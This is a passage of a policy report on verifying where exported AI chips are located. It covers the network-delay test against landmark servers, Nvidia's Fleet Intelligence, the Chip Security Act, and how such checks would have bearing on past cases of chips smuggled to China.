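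Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald cautions that some of these may be the same chips Megaspeed bought. The implied price of about $31,000 a chip is believable, but two people's recollections are much weaker evidence than invoices or serial numbers. If investigators confirmed the figure, Huang's deals alone would account for about half of Epoch's median estimate, and the estimates would probably have to go up.

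## Servers that report their own location

In every case so far, someone had to look for a machine or for documents about it. A working AI chip can also respond to a message over a network, and its response time limits how far it can be from the sender. Nvidia now offers software that reports where its chips are, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported chips.

### How a delay limits distance

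The random-number test that identifies a chip on site also works remotely if someone times the reply. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the number and measures how long the chip takes to return it signed with the chip's secret key.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. A smuggler couldn't get a faster reply by putting another computer beside the landmark server, because without the key that computer would have to fetch the reply from the real chip, which takes just as long. A server's internet address is much weaker evidence of its location, because the owner can route traffic through another country.

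Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to cover the distance twice, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark server. The chip is usually much closer than that limit, because cables don't run straight and the chip takes time to calculate its reply. Each millisecond it spends calculating adds 100 km to the limit. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chip and the server agree on a temporary secret beforehand, which leaves only a quick calculation for the timed step. They can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

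Suppose a landmark server in Johor tests chips that an importer says are in a nearby data centre. The nearest parts of mainland China, in southern Guangdong and southern Yunnan, are both about 2,200 km away.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Johor | Fastest possible reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Hainan, China's southern island province | 1,960 km | 20 ms |
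| Nearest point of mainland China | 2,200 km | 22 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

A chip that responds in 3 milliseconds can't be in China. The alarm threshold should still be well under 20 milliseconds, because radio and laser links carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a signal could reach Hainan and return in about 13 milliseconds, or reach the mainland and return in about 15. A threshold of 10 milliseconds would leave a margin for both.

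The test can confirm that a chip is near the landmark server, but it can't prove that the chip has left. A chip in Shanghai can't reply in 3 milliseconds, but congestion, an indirect cable route or a deliberate delay could make a chip in Johor take 60. A slow reply, or no reply, is therefore consistent with either location.

It also works less well close to China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a landmark server there would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out the mainland. To get a reply that fast, it would probably have to be in or near the same building as the chips. Singapore and Johor are so close together that ordinary network delays would hide the difference between them.

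### What Fleet Intelligence reports

When Nvidia first described its software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, it was an opt-in service for monitoring chips' use, configuration and errors. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's notes on the code, the agent collects data on the chips' power, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation, and on the server's ordinary processors, disks and network. It sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer sees the whole fleet on a dashboard.

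Most of this helps operators keep expensive chips cool and busy, which gives honest ones a reason to install the agent. The most important part for tracing is what Nvidia calls attestation, in which the chip produces cryptographic evidence of its identity and software, and Nvidia's service compares this with reference values. Daily.dev, a site for programmers, reports that attestation currently supports only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100 and H200, which appear in most of the US cases, can be in the inventory but don't get this check.

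According to Wccftech, Nvidia confirmed that the software helps indicate which country a chip is operating in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delay. If so, Nvidia is using some form of the delay test, and the strength of the result depends on where its landmark servers are and what delay limit it applies.

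The dashboard also groups servers enrolled at the same location into "compute zones". An auditor would need to know whether a zone's location comes from a measurement or from what the customer typed in during enrolment, because a location the customer typed in is just another end-user statement.

The service was voluntary until Nvidia announced its new compliance programme on 30 November 2026. Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The announcement includes no start date for the requirement and no penalty for customers whose chips stop reporting. Nvidia also promised to keep making its own visits after delivery, and created a national security and intelligence team under a new vice-president.

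Nvidia doesn't mention telecoms companies, universities, resellers or firms that buy servers for their own use in the requirement. Its wording also leaves it unclear whether an American company has to use the tool for machines it runs in Malaysia, where an Illinois server company opened its Asia-Pacific hub this year (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

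Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips worldwide, fewer than the about 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported, by Bloomberg's count. Coverage could grow quickly now that some customers have to use the tool. For now, most chips have never reported to it, so a missing report is very weak evidence of smuggling.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It also required exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. An August version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year but still required a mechanism that "permits location verification".

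The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June is looser. Commerce would have to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone illegally to China or another country under a US arms embargo. It could choose among these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
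- the delay test, using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location or someone appeared to have tampered with it. The bill sets deadlines of 210 days for a study, 270 days for draft rules and a year for final rules. If the president signed it on 31 December, chips might not need a mechanism until the end of 2027.

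The most useful provision for tracing is probably the one that would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current end user. Commerce could also require sellers and operators to supply this information. Washington could use such a record to answer the question Malaysia's trade minister put to it. But the text says that Commerce "may" keep the record, so a future secretary could decide not to.

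Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put American chipmakers at too great a disadvantage, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest this is a serious weakness. If Commerce chose only audits, the act could lead to more visits that buyers have time to prepare for.

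The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other bills to the defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

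Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders were expected to release the defence bill's final text within days. That text may differ from the June version, and neither chamber has voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

The second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would make evidence from China easier to interpret, because any Blackwell imported during the ban would be unlicensed, whereas an H200 there now may be licensed. The bill also deals with remote access to chips abroad. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment and wouldn't help trace chips.

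### Which cases would have raised an alarm

The dates in the table assume that every exported AI chip had to respond to a landmark server near its declared site within a month of delivery and every week after that. This requirement is stricter than anything Nvidia or Congress has proposed. The dates are hypothetical because the software didn't exist when most of these shipments took place.

| Case | When silence would have raised an alarm | What happened |
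|---|---|---|
| ALX | Autumn 2023 | Charges in August 2025 |
| Earthmade's 27 servers | Spring 2024 | Indictment in September 2026 |
| Super Micro's customer | During 2024 | Indictment in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Summer 2025, if chips were missing | Press reports of a gap in December 2025 |
| Keelung | A month after the first two servers arrived | Searches in May 2026 |
| Gigabyte's rack | Around the start of 2026 | Press report in November 2026 |
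| Aperia | Only if servers left the Singapore–Johor area | Anonymous tip and raids by February 2025 |
| Tampa; Houston's first order | Never, because the sales were domestic | Arrests in November 2025; agents detained a later shipment in February 2025 |
| INF Tech's chips in Jakarta | Never, because the chips were where they should be | Press report |

In the Earthmade and Super Micro cases, servers that reported their own location would have raised an alarm about two years before the charges. These reports help most when a seller waits for them before delivering more servers. If Super Micro had held back the second Keelung delivery until the first two servers reported from the rented hall, the alleged smugglers would have got two servers to China instead of 74. The servers would also have sent their location straight to a computer, so the Nvidia manager who allegedly vouched for the site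 would have had no report to falsify.

A dummy server couldn't have reported its location, but Super Micro's customer could have said that its machines were still in boxes. The rule therefore needs a deadline for switching machines on, with a visit to any buyer who misses it. Megaspeed could have offered the same excuse in summer 2025, but by December it would have been much harder to explain why tens of thousands of Blackwells weren't reporting. Investigators could also have counted those chips without estimating electricity use.

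The count would still have to start from a correct list of chips, and Nvidia's figure for Megaspeed was reportedly 50,000 too low. The licence applications and exporters' reports that BIS now receives under the November rule could help it check Nvidia's lists.

Location checks also cannot show who owns or uses a chip. If the two firms that allegedly bought Aperia's 917 servers ran them in Johor, the chips would have responded promptly to a landmark server, which could not have detected the change of owner. It also could not have revealed the Chinese company that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, or Alibaba's use of Megaspeed.

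The Tampa and Houston cases are harder to address because both began with domestic sales, which the act wouldn't cover, and an exporter who declares AI chips as "adapters" won't install tracking software before shipping them. Requiring the test for domestic sales too would have covered both cases, but Congress shows no sign of wanting that.

Once a chip is in China, its new owner can choose not to run the agent or can keep the server off the internet. The only useful evidence from Fleet Intelligence is then that the chip has stopped reporting. Because chips also go offline for repairs, it takes time to tell which ones may have been diverted. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, of which 2% are off for repairs on any given day, and secretly sends away another 500. On the first day, those 500 can't be distinguished from the 2,000 under repair. If only one in a thousand of the remaining chips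 stays off for a month, then after 30 days the list of offline chips contains about 100 that are still with the operator and all 500 that were sent away. That list would be reasonable grounds for an inspector to visit.

### Can it work, and what could go wrong?

Chipmakers have publicly disagreed about whether the test is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put this in writing. Two weeks later, Nvidia made its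 own tool compulsory for some customers, which is better evidence that he was right.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that working prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia doesn't currently offer attestation for those chips, but that may therefore be a choice about which products to support. The fund also objects to the trade groups' demand that the technology be validated at global scale before the government requires it, because nobody can do that without deploying it widely. The objection is fair, but a prototype on a few chips doesn't show how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the check because of bad networks. A trial in Malaysia and Singapore, with a few thousand chips whose locations inspectors had checked, would settle much of this within months.

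Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips in its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This suggests that tracking a large fleet is affordable. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, because Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to falsify the locations.

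A smuggler would have a strong reason to attack the system and physical access to the machine. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a cheap computer in Johor to respond in the chip's place while the chip ran in Shanghai. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 worth of equipment to extract similar keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attack did not extract the keys inside Nvidia's chips. Extracting a key from one machine is also much easier than doing so for thousands, each with its own key, so the delay test could still stop large schemes even if it sometimes failed on small ones.

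Operators worry about installing a program that sends data to their supplier. Figures on power and utilisation could reveal how well their business is doing, and a flaw in the agent could give hackers a way into every server that runs it. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can look for flaws. A simpler protection would be to separate the location test from the other monitoring, because the test needs only the chip's identity and the delay. The act would require Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms later, and to allow for countries' data privacy laws.

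Cost seems a smaller problem. Fleet Intelligence is free for owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks. But someone would have to run the landmark servers and investigate the alarms, and BIS already has more leads than it can handle.

Chinese officials fear instead that software for locating a chip could also switch it off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and when it announced its monitoring software that December, it told CNBC, "There is no kill switch" (Vietnam Star). The fear is still understandable, because Foster's original plan, as Reuters reported in May 2025, included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up.

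The June 2026 text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that limits where a chip will work. It doesn't ban either one, because it also leaves the department's other powers intact. A clear ban would reassure foreign buyers more, including those in Malaysia and Singapore who have no plans to send anything to China. It would do little to hinder tracing, since the delay test works without controlling the chip.

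None of this would help much with the chips that have already reached China, which number in the hundreds of thousands by Epoch's median estimate. Their users have no reason to install the agent, and the oldest chips, such as the A100, were made before Nvidia built in suitable keys. But data-centre chips go out of date within a few years, so Chinese buyers who want newer ones will have to keep obtaining them. The test would apply to those purchases if Commerce requires it and the chips go through a foreign buyer who has to declare a site.
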